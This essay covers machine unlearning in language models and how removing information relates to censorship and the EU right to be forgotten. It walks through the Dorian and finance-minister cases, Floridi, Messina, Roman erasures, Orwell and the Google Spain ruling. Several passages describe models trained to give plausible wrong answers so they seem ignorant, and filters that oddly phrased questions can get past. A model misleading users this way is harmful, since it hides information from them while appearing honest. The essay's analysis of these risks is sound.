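# Selective Forgetting and Censorship: The Ethics of Erasing Information from AI Models, Public Records and Memory

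## What does it mean for a trained model to forget?

Selective forgetting is the deliberate removal of particular information from something that holds it. A newspaper can take an article out of its archive, a search engine can drop a link, and an AI developer can try to remove a fact from a trained model. Novelists and film-makers have imagined doctors who do the same to a patient's memory. Some people see such removals as a means of censorship, since they let whoever controls them decide what everyone else can find out. Others see them as protection for people whom a permanent record would harm, such as a man whose old debts come up whenever someone searches for his name. The *right to be forgotten* in European Union law offers some of this protection. It lets a person (the *data subject*, in legal language) demand, with exceptions, that organisations erase personal data about them or that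 a search engine stop linking to it.

AI models make the disagreement harder to settle because "the company made the model forget it" can describe several operations that differ in cost and, more importantly, in what the model can still do afterwards.

### How a fact gets into a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, calculates a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next in a text. The result depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. The developer's software gives the model a passage and computes an error score, the *loss*, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next. The software then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a tiny amount in that direction.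 After a huge number of repetitions, the model predicts text well. It can also answer questions, since predicting the word after "The capital of France is" means giving "Paris" a high probability.

Each training passage shifts billions of a model's weights very slightly, so each weight ends up carrying the combined effect of a vast number of passages. A database might store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in a row that can be deleted, but a model has no such row. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can point to the numbers that hold a given training example and cut them out. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as changing the regions that researchers had identified as holding the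 fact.

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. Deciding which data belong in each set can be hard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a request to "forget Stephen King" covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or other people's discussion of the film adaptations.

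### Dorian's case

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) describe a hypothetical case with a much more clearly defined forget set. Someone posts a series of false fraud allegations about a man named Dorian on anonymous forums. The allegations never spread further and the posts later disappear from the web, but a developer has already included them in a language model's training data. Dorian's name is unusual, so the model strongly associates it with the accusations. It repeats them when a user types his full name, sometimes even when the question has nothing to do with crime. Dorian asks the developer to remove this association but wants the model to keep telling people that he is an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

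The forum posts in Dorian's case have already been deleted, but this has not helped him. The model answers using weights that the posts have already changed, without consulting the forum. As Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Undone*, deleting a stored record does not remove its influence on models already trained on it. Aslam and colleagues consider only one remedy for Dorian, approximate unlearning, but his case illustrates the others just as well.

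### Exclusion and exact unlearning

*Exclusion* means keeping material out of the training data. If the developer had left out the posts, the model could still describe Dorian's business and garden, provided other pages mention them, but it would have no source for the fraud story. It might invent a fraud story, since models can make up plausible details when they lack evidence, but it would not be repeating what the forum users wrote.

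To exclude harmful material, somebody has to recognise it before training begins, and nobody sifting billions of web pages would have known that these particular posts were lies. Exclusion therefore works better for whole categories, such as a website or a type of image, than for individual people. Aslam and colleagues complain that research has nonetheless neglected exclusion and concentrated on fixing models after training.

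*Exact unlearning* applies the same idea after training. The developer removes the forget set and trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data, the retain set. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the passages, so two runs on identical data yield different weights. Under the formal definition that Yoon and colleagues use, an unlearning procedure is therefore exact if it produces each possible outcome with the same probability as fresh training on the retain set would.

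Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. One shortcut, SISA, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate sub-model on each and saves intermediate versions, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-model that saw the data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that SISA guarantees exact unlearning, but that its overhead is prohibitive for large language models, for which it considers exact unlearning infeasible. Aslam and colleagues are less willing to accept that conclusion. They cite Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which filtered explicit images out of its training data and trained version 2.0 from scratch, but did not remove the work of artists who had objected to its use. They take this as evidence that developers can retrain when they want to.

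Both positions can be right. A company can fold one large removal into a new version that it already plans to train, but a full training run for each request like Dorian's would be unreasonable. Bogen and colleagues mention the obvious compromise of collecting requests and carrying them out together in periodic retraining runs. Dorian would then have to wait until the next run, with the old model still in use.

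After retraining, the posts would have no influence on the model, just as if they had been excluded from the start. Fortunately for him, the allegations never spread. If a local newspaper had reported them and the developer had put only the forum posts in the forget set, the article would be in the retain set, and the retrained model could repeat the accusation and still meet the definition of exact unlearning. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They see exact unlearning as a promise to remove the influence of specified data, and they consider it a different goal to keep a model silent on a subject whatever the remaining data contain. Retraining also does not prevent a user from pasting the old accusation into a prompt and asking the model to elaborate.

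### Approximate unlearning

*Approximate unlearning* starts from the existing weights and adjusts them, without full retraining. Most methods for language models aim to raise the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. In the basic version, the software looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, which start at their trained values. F(θ) is the model's average prediction error on the forget set, and R(θ) is its average prediction error on the retain set. The developer chooses λ (lambda), a number that is never negative, to set how heavily the retain set counts. L(θ) is the total. Because F has a minus sign, raising F lowers L, so the software runs ordinary training backwards on the posts about Dorian, a process called *gradient ascent*, while training normally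 on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that some methods add a further term that penalises moving the weights far from their original values.

The formula has two problems. The first is that prediction error has no upper limit, so −F can fall forever. Unless something stops it, training keeps making the model worse at the forum posts long after the model has stopped repeating them, and Ren and colleagues report that this can end in a general collapse of the model's abilities. The retain term and early stopping both limit the damage. The second problem is that gradient ascent treats every word in the forget set alike. A post that reads "Dorian, who runs a garden business, cheated his customers" contains one lie and several harmless words, and the method trains the model against all of them. Legitimate knowledge that disappears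 along with the target is *collateral loss*. In this case, the model could forget that Dorian runs a garden business as well as the claim that he cheated his customers.

If the forgetting succeeds, the model stops producing the accusation when a user asks about Dorian but still describes his work. The formula does not specify what the model should say instead, so a user might get a sensible answer, gibberish or a new falsehood. Traces of the original link may also remain in the weights, and a determined user may be able to extract them. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

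Yoon and colleagues want developers to measure how closely the adjusted model matches one retrained without the forget set, or the best available stand-in for it. This is a stricter test than checking that the accusation no longer appears. A model that refuses every question containing Dorian's name would pass the simpler test but fail the stricter one, because a retrained model would still answer questions about his garden.

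### Suppression and delisting

*Suppression* stops a model from stating something that its weights still encode. In refusal training, the developer adjusts the weights further until the model answers questions about the allegations with "I don't know" or a polite refusal. A filter leaves the weights alone and checks the user's question or the model's answer. When GitHub's programming assistant Copilot produced near-copies of public code, the company kept the model and added a filter that blocks exact matches.

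After suppression, the model doesn't reveal the fraud story to most users. But it still links Dorian's name to the accusation, and an oddly phrased question may get past the safeguard. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filtering system usually has to store the information it blocks in order to recognise it, so the developer may well also keep an entry that puts Dorian's name next to the word "fraud".

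The closest parallel to suppression outside AI is *delisting*, in which a search engine removes a link from the results for a person's name while the page itself stays online. In the best-known case, the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that Google had to remove links about the past financial troubles of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, from searches for his name. Dorian's case is the reverse, because the forum posts are gone and the accusation survives only in the model. A search engine has nothing left to delist, and even if the posts were still online, delisting them would not change the model's weights.

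The philosopher Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, uses the González case to distinguish information that is *unavailable*, because someone has permanently deleted it, from information that is *inaccessible*, because it still exists but people cannot readily get at it. His example of unavailability is the UK Information Commissioner's requirement that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 data scandal, delete the data it held. The information about González was only inaccessible, and only in some places, because people could still find it by searching from outside the EU or by using software that disguised their location. Information blocked by a chatbot's filter is inaccessible in much the same way. Floridi writes that such a system "knows" the answer but "refuses" to give it (the quotation marks are his), and he would prefer that it did not contain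 the answer at all. He hoped that unlearning would make information in models unavailable.

Aslam and colleagues make a finer distinction, between three modes of forgetting. By "knowing" they mean only that a system has encoded something in a way that lets it reproduce the thing or act on it, without implying belief. *Never knowing* covers both exclusion and exact unlearning. *Knowing and then imperfectly forgetting* corresponds to approximate unlearning. *Knowing but not acting* corresponds to suppression, which they do not regard as forgetting in the strict sense. Their scheme is more useful than Floridi's pair for judging approximate unlearning, which aims to make information unavailable but may only make it inaccessible. It also explains why Dorian might object to a filter that never failed. Aslam and colleagues compare him to the citizens of a state that records everyone's movements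 and promises never to use the files. The citizens object to the state having the files at all, so even a sincere promise does not resolve their complaint.

### Three questions to put to any removal

Floridi notes that blocking is easy to impose and just as easy to undo. An operator can switch off a filter in a moment. Changes to the weights may be less permanent than they look. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that a small amount of further training could easily restore the original behaviour of models that had appeared to forget. To reverse exact unlearning, the developer would have to train on the posts again or go back to the old weights.

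*Can outsiders see it?* Users can see a refusal, but other methods are harder to spot. Ren and colleagues describe training a model on plausible wrong answers so that it looks merely ignorant. Specialists may still notice. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that outsiders may be able to infer *which* targets a developer removed, even when they cannot retrieve the content. This visibility helps anyone checking for censorship, but it has a drawback for Dorian, since people who learn that a company removed something about him will wonder what it was.

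*Does a copy survive elsewhere?* Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion, but the earlier version 1.5 still circulates through unofficial channels. If anyone could download Dorian's model, the old weights are on other people's computers and will keep repeating the accusation. Information can also survive within a single product. Many AI systems now look things up in document stores and keep notes on past conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that these stores, caches and memories can hold information, or bring it back, after the developer has changed the model. Even a perfectly retrained model could still call Dorian a fraud if an assistant built on it had saved a summary of last month's chat about him.

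## When does erasing information amount to censorship?

The accusation against Dorian was false, so few people would call its removal censorship. It is harder to judge the removal of true information. Suppose that fifteen years ago a local newspaper accurately reported, in the same week, that a cobbler and a young lawyer had each had their house repossessed by a bank. Both have long since paid what they owed, and the lawyer is now the finance minister. A language model trained on the newspaper's archive repeats both stories to anyone who asks. The cobbler and the minister each ask the developer to make the model forget, and the developer agrees.

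Most people would probably feel that the cobbler deserved her relief and that something went wrong in the minister's case. Yet the developer did the same thing to the weights both times, and the information was of the same kind. Accounts of censorship disagree about whether the difference lies in the censor's reasons, in who the censor is, or in what the audience loses.

### The censor's reasons

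In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher J.P. Messina defines censorship as an attempt to suppress expressive content because the censor thinks it dangerous, sees it as a threat to moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or expects it to hurt the censor's own material interests. The definition depends on the censor's reason because preventing speech, even intentionally, is not always censorship. A surgeon who takes out your tonsils stops you from speaking, a teacher who marks down students for talking without raising a hand means to discourage speech, and a magazine editor deliberately rejects most submissions. On Messina's definition, an editor who turns down an article for lack of space is not a censor, but the American network CBS was one when it cut a song critical of Chinese censorship from its series *The Good Fight* to protect its business.

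The University of Derby's *The nature of censorship* quotes a broader definition from Mathiesen (2008), which covers any attempt to limit access to something its author has made public, if the person limiting access believes that access would be bad.

Both definitions treat the cobbler's case and the minister's alike. If the developer removes the cobbler's story because it harms her, it acts on a belief that access is bad. If it removes the story for fear of a lawsuit, it is protecting its material interests. The cobbler also fits Messina's definition, because she loses loans and customers over the story. The minister may even have the more sympathetic motive, if he only wants to spare his children. An act meant to protect people can still be censorship. *Barriers to FoAE Censorship* (2023), from the Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends, lists the protection of children and responses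 to alleged defamation among the usual motives for censorship, along with political and security concerns.

Messina accepts this kind of result because he treats whether an act is censorship and whether it is wrong as separate questions. If CBS had cut a scene that taught viewers to build a bomb just before a tense political rally, it would still have censored the scene, but it would have been right to do so. Dwyer, in *Censorship*, also favours a neutral definition. She argues that anyone who defines censorship as wrong has merely asserted what the censor denies. But under a neutral definition, calling an act censorship does little to show whether it is wrong. The Washington Examiner's review of Messina, *Does it take a government to censor?*, gives the example of an editor in chief who scraps a commissioned editorial on identity politics because subscribers would cancel. The reviewer writes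 that this looks like the censorship people worry about, but that Messina's definition also covers commercial decisions that look much more innocent.

Motive still helps distinguish suppression from accident. Suppose that unlearning the cobbler's story also erases the minister's because the two reports were so alike. Voters have lost information, but nobody has censored it. Similarly, Andrew I. Cohen and Andrew Jason Cohen argue in *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'* that a neighbour whose lawnmower drowns out your conversation has not censored you.

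### The censor's identity

Some people use the word "censorship" only for acts of government. In a definition collected by PBS, the American public broadcaster, the campaign group Morality in Media recognises only *prior restraint* by government, meaning a ban imposed before publication. Similarly, the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government censorship but leaves private institutions generally free to restrict speech, as the free-speech organisation FIRE explains in its notes to the podcast *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*.

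The word "censorship" has not always referred mainly to the state. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Meaning of Censorship*, Thomas Jefferson called the people the only censors of their governors, and they judged politicians through newspapers. John Stuart Mill feared the "hostile and dreaded censorship" of public opinion. The word settled into its present association with official control only in the decades around his *On Liberty* (1859). Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, notes that debate about free speech has lately moved from an exclusive focus on the state towards threats from society.

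The state-only test gives awkward answers in the two debt cases. It counts a court's order to remove the cobbler's story as censorship, but not a private developer's decision to quietly grant the finance minister's request. The test is also hard to apply when nobody can tell who made the decision. Ex Urbe's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* observes that people who hear of a suppressed book or film almost always ask first whether the government did it or the company did it under pressure. A developer that hopes for government contracts might grant the minister's request without being threatened.

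Cohen and Cohen argue that if only states could censor, the word "government" in "government censorship" would be redundant. They let any agent count, including a parent who hushes a child at bedtime. They also hold that private bodies may often do what states may not, because the censor's identity affects how much damage it can do. Messina gives two reasons for restricting the state more tightly. The first is its record. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a socialist who had sent draftees leaflets against conscription, by comparing the leaflets to a false cry of fire in a theatre, and so used a sensible exception to suppress dissent. A legal power to erase records of cobblers' debts could expand in the same way until it covered ministers. The second reason is that people can leave a private platform much more easily than a country.

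That second reason holds only while people have somewhere else to go. Mill, whom Messina quotes, thought social pressure could leave people "fewer means of escape" than the law does.

### The audience's loss

Mill wrote that silencing an opinion robs the human race, including people not yet born. He argued that others lose the chance to correct their mistakes if the opinion is right, and lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged if the opinion is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* likewise gives weight to people's interest in hearing others as well as in speaking.

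On this account, the two debts differ. The cobbler's customers want to know whether she can mend shoes, and a fifteen-year-old repossession has no bearing on that. The finance minister makes rules for banks, so voters might reasonably ask whether he owes a favour to the bank that took his house, or holds a grudge against it. They might conclude that the story doesn't matter, but he should not decide that for them.

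The audience test also suits AI models better than definitions centred on the speaker. Cohen and Cohen define censorship as intentionally denying someone a liberty to express themselves or communicate. When a developer removes the repossession story from a model, the newspaper remains free to print it again, and it never had a right to speak through the model. The model's answers are shaped by countless passages and are nobody's speech in the ordinary sense. It is therefore hard to name a silenced speaker, but people who would have asked the model about the minister have plainly lost a source of information.

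One complication is that Mill was writing about opinions, and a repossession is a fact. His point about the value of hearing false views therefore has little relevance here, although his point about losing the truth fully applies. Another is that a fact's importance can change over time. If the young lawyer had asked for the removal fifteen years ago, he would have been as obscure as the cobbler, and a developer applying the audience test would have agreed. The cobbler, too, could run for mayor next year. Messina stresses Mill's warning that people are badly overconfident about which opinions they can safely suppress, and the same goes for predictions about which facts will matter.

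A definition of censorship has to include intention as well as the effect on the audience, since an accidental fire in an archive also deprives readers of information. A workable account would treat censorship as deliberately keeping information from people because of its content, and would judge how bad a case is mainly by what those people lose. Cohen and Cohen propose measuring restrictions on speakers by how many people they affect, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long, and these criteria apply easily to audiences too. By that measure, a change to a widely used model could be a severe restriction.

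### The argument that unlearning can serve censorship

Floridi warned in 2023, when unlearning was new, that autocrats or criminals could use it for censorship and propaganda, a risk he called *misuse*. He wrote that it is difficult to decide which information is undesirable, and he imagined misuse growing into a "massive *damnatio memoriae* of *1984* proportions". People who build unlearning methods have begun to raise similar concerns. *Replay What Matters* (2026), a technical paper on a more efficient method, acknowledges in its ethics statement that others may misuse such techniques to suppress information or obscure accountability. Jiayu Chen's *Digital amnesia* (2025), a two-page article in *AI & Society*, extends the concern from particular facts to what a whole culture remembers, linking unlearning to what its subtitle calls "the fragility of cultural memory".

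The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Many people get much of their information from a few AI models.
2. Whoever controls one of these models can use unlearning to remove chosen information from it.
3. Ordinary users cannot tell a removal from simple ignorance, so they have no reason to look elsewhere.
4. Developers who build new models from the altered one pass the gap on.
5. Some people who control these models, or who can put pressure on those who do, want to hide information that the public has good reason to have.
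6. Deliberately keeping such information from the public because of what it reveals is censorship.

Therefore, unlearning can serve as a means of censorship, and it can do so widely and in secret.

The premises about control, motive and the meaning of censorship are enough to show that unlearning *can* serve censorship. That is a modest claim, since scissors can also be used to censor. The premises about reliance, invisibility and inheritance are meant to show that unlearning would be an especially effective tool for censorship, so it matters how much of what they describe is new.

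People depended on a few sources of information before AI. Messina's example is North Korea, where people get nearly all their news from the government. With AI, people come to depend on the source by choice, and a chatbot usually returns a single answer, whereas a search engine returns links to many publishers, who may contradict one another. The Network Law Review describes language models as gradually becoming a major source of information, and Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025) warns that they could reduce the diversity of collective memory. A single removal matters less when developers compete, because people can ask a rival's model if the minister persuades only one developer. They lose that option if his government can pressure every developer at once.

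The invisibility of the gap is the premise most plausibly specific to AI, although it has precedents. *Peering down the Memory Hole* reports that Chinese platforms comparable to JSTOR, the online library of academic journals, have stealthily redacted their holdings. A scholar who suspects this can compare the online version with a printed volume of the journal. A model has no table of contents to check, and it fails to reproduce most local news for innocent reasons, so a user can infer nothing from its failure to mention one repossession. Specialists can look for signs of unlearning, as Chen, Pal and colleagues did with their classifier for detecting unlearned models, but someone asking a chatbot about the finance minister has no such tool and no reason to look for one.

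A new model can inherit a gap from an existing one in two ways. A developer may download the existing model's weights and train them further for a new purpose, or may train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a process called *distillation*. A small model cannot learn the repossession story from answers that never mention it. Encyclopaedias have long copied one another's omissions too, but their editors could read what they were copying, whereas no one can read through a model's weights. The gap may not always persist, however. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* suggests that a little further training may bring back material removed by approximate unlearning, so some models derived from the altered one might tell the story again by accident. Later models inherit the gap most reliably when the developer excluded the material from training or retrained without it, because then nothing remains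 to resurface.

Another of Floridi's risks is *underuse*: developers will settle for blocking even where people need real removal, because blocking is so much cheaper and more flexible. A censor might choose blocking for the same reasons. But when a filter refuses to discuss the minister's house, users can infer that there is something to find, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Unlearning appeals to a censor for the same reason it appealed to Floridi as a remedy for privacy violations: if it works, the information is no longer there to extract.

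Floridi's remaining risk, *overuse*, involves well-meaning developers. If forgetting becomes quick and cheap, they may collect whatever they like and remove it only when someone complains. He thinks social media companies and search engines already behave this way. This isn't censorship, but it would make removal a routine response to complaints. A government minister's request would then arrive among thousands of others, backed by better lawyers than most people have.

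Makovska and colleagues argue that forgetting is "never neutral" and that the same operation can protect people or silence them. One of their examples is Russian propaganda. When it dominates a training corpus, models repeat its account of events, sometimes without a disclaimer. Making a model forget the propaganda might protect its users, although the paper leaves open whether unlearning can repair this damage. The propaganda's writers would call its removal censorship, and under a neutral definition of censorship they would be right. Makovska and colleagues also warn about removing the perspectives of groups that already appear rarely in the data. A few deletions can remove most of what a model has about a small community but would barely affect what it has about a large country.

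### Three cases of imposed forgetting

*Damnatio memoriae*, Latin for "condemnation of memory", is a modern name for the Roman practice of attacking the names and portraits of disgraced people, emperors included. After the emperor Caracalla had his brother and co-ruler Geta killed in 211, masons chiselled Geta's name off monuments across the empire. On the Arch of Septimius Severus in Rome, they removed the bronze letters that named him and filled the space with extra praise for his father and brother. Scholars have read the old text from the holes that held the original letters.

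Historians disagree about what such erasures achieved. Charles Hedrick argued in *History and Silence* (2000) that they dishonoured their victims but helped preserve their memory by drawing attention to them. Harriet Flower, in *The Art of Forgetting* (2006), puts more weight on the variety of Roman sanctions, some of which aimed at disgrace and others at oblivion. The surviving evidence is biased towards Hedrick's view, because a perfect erasure would have left historians nothing to study. The same bias affects research on AI models, where a failed removal is much easier to demonstrate than a successful one.

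The Roman case shows that people can learn something from a visible gap. A chatbot that refuses to talk about the minister's house resembles the chiselled stone, whereas one that has unlearned the story resembles a stone on which the story was never carved. The comparison fails in one respect, because Geta's brother imposed the forgetting on him as a punishment, while the cobbler asked for it as a kindness.

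In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the censors replace information as well as erase it. Winston Smith works at the Ministry of Truth, where he rewrites old newspaper articles to agree with the ruling Party's current claims. The ministry reprints the issue, destroys the original and files the new version. Waste paper goes into the "memory hole", a slot in the wall that leads to a furnace. Smith replaces a disgraced official in one article with a war hero he has invented. A model can do something comparable if its developer trains it on plausible wrong answers. A false answer such as "The minister has never had money troubles" is worse than no answer, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking.

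Unlike the ministry in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, an AI developer does not control every copy of a newspaper. A closer parallel is Amazon's remote deletion of that novel from customers' Kindles in 2009, which *The Political Threats of Vanishing Culture* (Menna and Bailey, 2026) recalls. Amazon acted because the company selling that edition did not hold the rights, so it is doubtful that the deletion was censorship on Messina's definition. It was alarming because it showed that one seller could reach into so many homes at once. A chatbot's operator has the same reach, but its users may not notice that something has been removed, as Kindle owners did.

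In Yoko Ogawa's novel *The Memory Police* (1994), the erasure happens in people's minds. On an unnamed island, things disappear one after another, including perfume, birds and roses. The inhabitants wake with a sense that something has changed, throw away or burn any examples that remain, and soon cannot recall what the thing meant to them. After the birds go, the narrator watches one fly past and feels nothing. A few people still remember, and the Memory Police hunt them down. This kind of forgetting also keeps people from asking about what was lost. Someone who has never heard of the repossession will not ask any model about it, so a truthful answer would do them no good.

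The comparison is also weakest here, because the islanders lose memories they used to have, while unlearning does not change anyone's memory. Everyone who remembers the repossession will still remember it, and the gap affects only those who come later and rely on the model. Unlearning also does not involve hunting down the people who remember. To get the result in Ogawa's novel, a government would also have to go after the newspaper and the witnesses, which it could do without AI.

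### How far the replies go

Floridi does not treat every deletion as censorship. He distinguishes a *censorship culture*, which he associates with content that is forbidden in itself, such as violent or pornographic material, from a *delete culture*, in which people remove information that is legal in itself, usually because making it available infringes someone's privacy or intellectual property. On this view, removing the cobbler's debt is an ordinary privacy measure. The distinction answers anyone who thinks that all removal is censorship, but it helps little with the minister, whose repossession is also legal information about a private matter and who would also cite privacy. It also leaves out the quiet removal of a lawful essay because it embarrasses someone powerful, which most people would find more troubling than a ban on violent images. Floridi's warning about misuse shows that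 he recognises the danger, but his distinction gives an outsider no way to tell legitimate removals from misuse.

A stronger reply is that the information is still available elsewhere. The newspaper's archive holds the repossession story, and a public library and a rival's model may too. Cohen and Cohen use a similar argument about social media, which they call the *substitution objection*. Someone who claims a right to speak on a private platform must show that nothing else could replace it, and they think that sidewalks, billboards and letters to the editor usually can. Applied to readers, the reply is strong for information about a finance minister, because opponents and the press have good reason to search the archives, but much weaker for an event that only one small newspaper covered.

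Using data from the Chinese internet and leaks from the country's Propaganda Department, the political scientist Margaret Roberts found in *Censored* (2018) that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to get round. In an interview in The Monkey Cage, *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), she discussed two methods besides fear of punishment. *Friction* makes information slower or more awkward to get, and *flooding* buries it under other material. Removing a story from a popular chatbot is a form of friction, because a curious person then has to know that the newspaper archive exists and take the trouble to use it. Roberts studied a state that controls much more than a chatbot, so a single deletion would presumably have a smaller effect, but her finding still undermines the idea that a removal is harmless if the source survives.

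Sources don't always survive, either. Menna and Bailey write as advocates for the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, but they give concrete examples. Just before the start of term in 2022, the publisher Wiley withdrew 1,300 e-books without notice from a collection that George Washington University subscribed to. The owner of MTV News took thousands of articles and interviews offline. Some news publishers now limit the Internet Archive's access to their sites because they worry that AI companies will train on the archived copies. If the local newspaper closes and nobody has saved its website, a model trained on the old pages might be one of the few places where the repossession story can still be found.

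The last reply is that all curation leaves things out. Messina notes that some theorists go further and count every act of selection as censorship, because nobody could communicate without selecting. Makovska and colleagues describe how people who work with data decide at every stage what to collect, how to label it and what to discard as noise. No training set can include everything, so omission alone cannot amount to censorship. Editing and censorship have also overlapped in history. Messina discusses the historian Robert Darnton, who found that many official censors saw themselves as men of letters and spent much of their time improving books and keeping bad writing from the public. Messina replies that they were both editors and censors.

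Curation can silence people unintentionally. Makovska and colleagues point to populations missing from data because collectors saw little economic or political value in them. Messina's definition would not count most of these omissions as censorship, since no one was trying to suppress anything, but the audience may lose more than in many deliberate cases. Curation is a weak defence of targeted unlearning, however. A developer who drops a whole archive of old local news because the scans are poor is curating, even if the minister's story is lost with it. Keeping the archive but running an unlearning procedure on that one story after a letter from the minister's office is a different kind of decision.

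## Is the right to be forgotten a form of censorship?

European courts have been deciding cases like those of the cobbler and the finance minister since 2014, and the first was also about property and an old debt. In early 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a Spanish daily newspaper, printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. The Ministry of Labour had ordered the paper to publish the notices to attract bidders. The paper later put its back issues online, and by 2009 anyone who typed Costeja's name into Google found the notices, although he had settled the matter years before.

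Costeja wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, or hide them from search engines, and he wanted Google to stop showing them in searches for his name. In July 2010 the Spanish Data Protection Agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because the ministry's order had made publication lawful, but upheld his complaint against Google. Google challenged that decision in court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive.

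In June 2013 Niilo Jääskinen, an *advocate general* who independently advised the court before it ruled, proposed that Google should win. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-131/12* (2013), a press release, he thought that a search engine has no control over what other people's pages contain and that the directive created no general right to be forgotten. In his view, wanting to hide information was not a good enough reason to stop its spread. He argued that forcing a search engine to suppress lawful information would amount to censorship of the publisher by a private company. He also predicted that search engines would either drop every link that anyone objected to or face an unmanageable number of requests. He warned that making a newspaper's online issue differ from the printed one would falsify history.

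In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that searching for a person's name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, which would be very hard to assemble without a search engine. Google was therefore responsible for something beyond what the newspaper had done. The court held that a link to a true and lawful page can become unlawful if the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" in view of the time that has passed. The person does not have to show that the link causes harm. Privacy *as a rule* outweighs both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the name, unless the public's interest is particularly strong, for instance because the person plays a role in public life. The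 court saw no such interest in a sixteen-year-old auction, but left the final finding to the Spanish judges.

*La Vanguardia*'s pages stayed online, and a reader who searched for something other than Costeja's name could still find them. The judgment gave his full name and described the debt, and newspapers around the world repeated both. In 2015 he asked the Spanish agency to have links to commentary about the case delisted, but it refused because the case had become a matter of public interest.

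If censorship means deliberately keeping information from people because of its content, the order against Google was censorship, though a mild case because it affected only one kind of search in one group of countries. Critics of the right to be forgotten say it still takes something important from the public, and does so through an unfair procedure.

### What Article 17 requires

In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive. Its Article 17, headed "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')", covers any *controller*, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A person can demand erasure if the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, if it relied on consent that the person has withdrawn, or if it used the data unlawfully. Data that an online service collected from a child also qualify. A person can also object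 to the use of the data. The old directive required the person to show compelling grounds for objecting, but Article 21 of the GDPR requires the controller to show compelling grounds for continuing.

The right does not apply where the controller needs the data for one of these purposes:

- exercising the right of freedom of expression and information;
- meeting a legal obligation or carrying out an official task;
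- protecting public health;
- archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it;
- making or defending a legal claim.

Each exception applies only where keeping the data is necessary, so a newspaper cannot refuse an erasure request merely because it is a newspaper. Someone has to decide whether the person's name is still necessary in the article. The archiving exception protects a national archive but would be hard to extend to a search engine, which can instead invoke its users' freedom of information. Lawyers still disagree about how Article 17 applies to a trained AI model.

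### The loss of true information

In *The Right to Be Forgotten* (2012), the American legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen called the right proposed in an early draft of the regulation the biggest threat to free speech on the internet in the coming decade. He borrowed a scheme from Peter Fleischer, Google's chief privacy counsel, that sorts claims by how much they threaten speech. In the first kind, people want to delete something they posted themselves, which Rosen considered harmless because social networks already allowed it. In the second, they want to delete copies that others have made, such as friends' reposts of a teenager's photograph of herself with a beer bottle. In the third, they want to delete what somebody else has published about them. Rosen objected that the draft treated all three alike, because it defined personal data as any information relating to a person. The final regulation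 kept that definition, and Costeja's claim was of the third kind, which worried Rosen most.

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches digital law at Harvard, made a similar objection the day after the judgment. In *Don't Force Google to 'Forget'* he called the ruling "a form of censorship" because it let individuals obstruct access to facts about themselves in public documents. He also found it strangely narrow, since it restricted only the search engine's listing and left the web page itself online.

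The objection has particular force in Latin America. In *The Right to Be Forgotten* (2014), the Argentine lawyer Eduardo Bertoni reports a colleague's remark that the name itself was an affront to the region, which had spent decades trying to find out what happened under its military dictatorships. Bertoni imagines people who took part in massive human rights violations asking a search engine to hide the evidence because it is out of date. He also argues that delisting widens the gap between people who know where to look for information and people who depend on a search engine.

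The reply to Bertoni's first point is that the court made an exception for information in which the public has a strong interest. Google's running report, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, includes a sample decision close to the case he feared. Someone in Belgium asked Google to delist two news articles from 2007 and two archived documents from the 1980s, all describing important historical events in a South American country in which the person had been involved. The person said the pages put them and their family at risk. Google refused because of the historical nature of the events. Google chooses which decisions to publish, so the example cannot show how often it gets such cases right.

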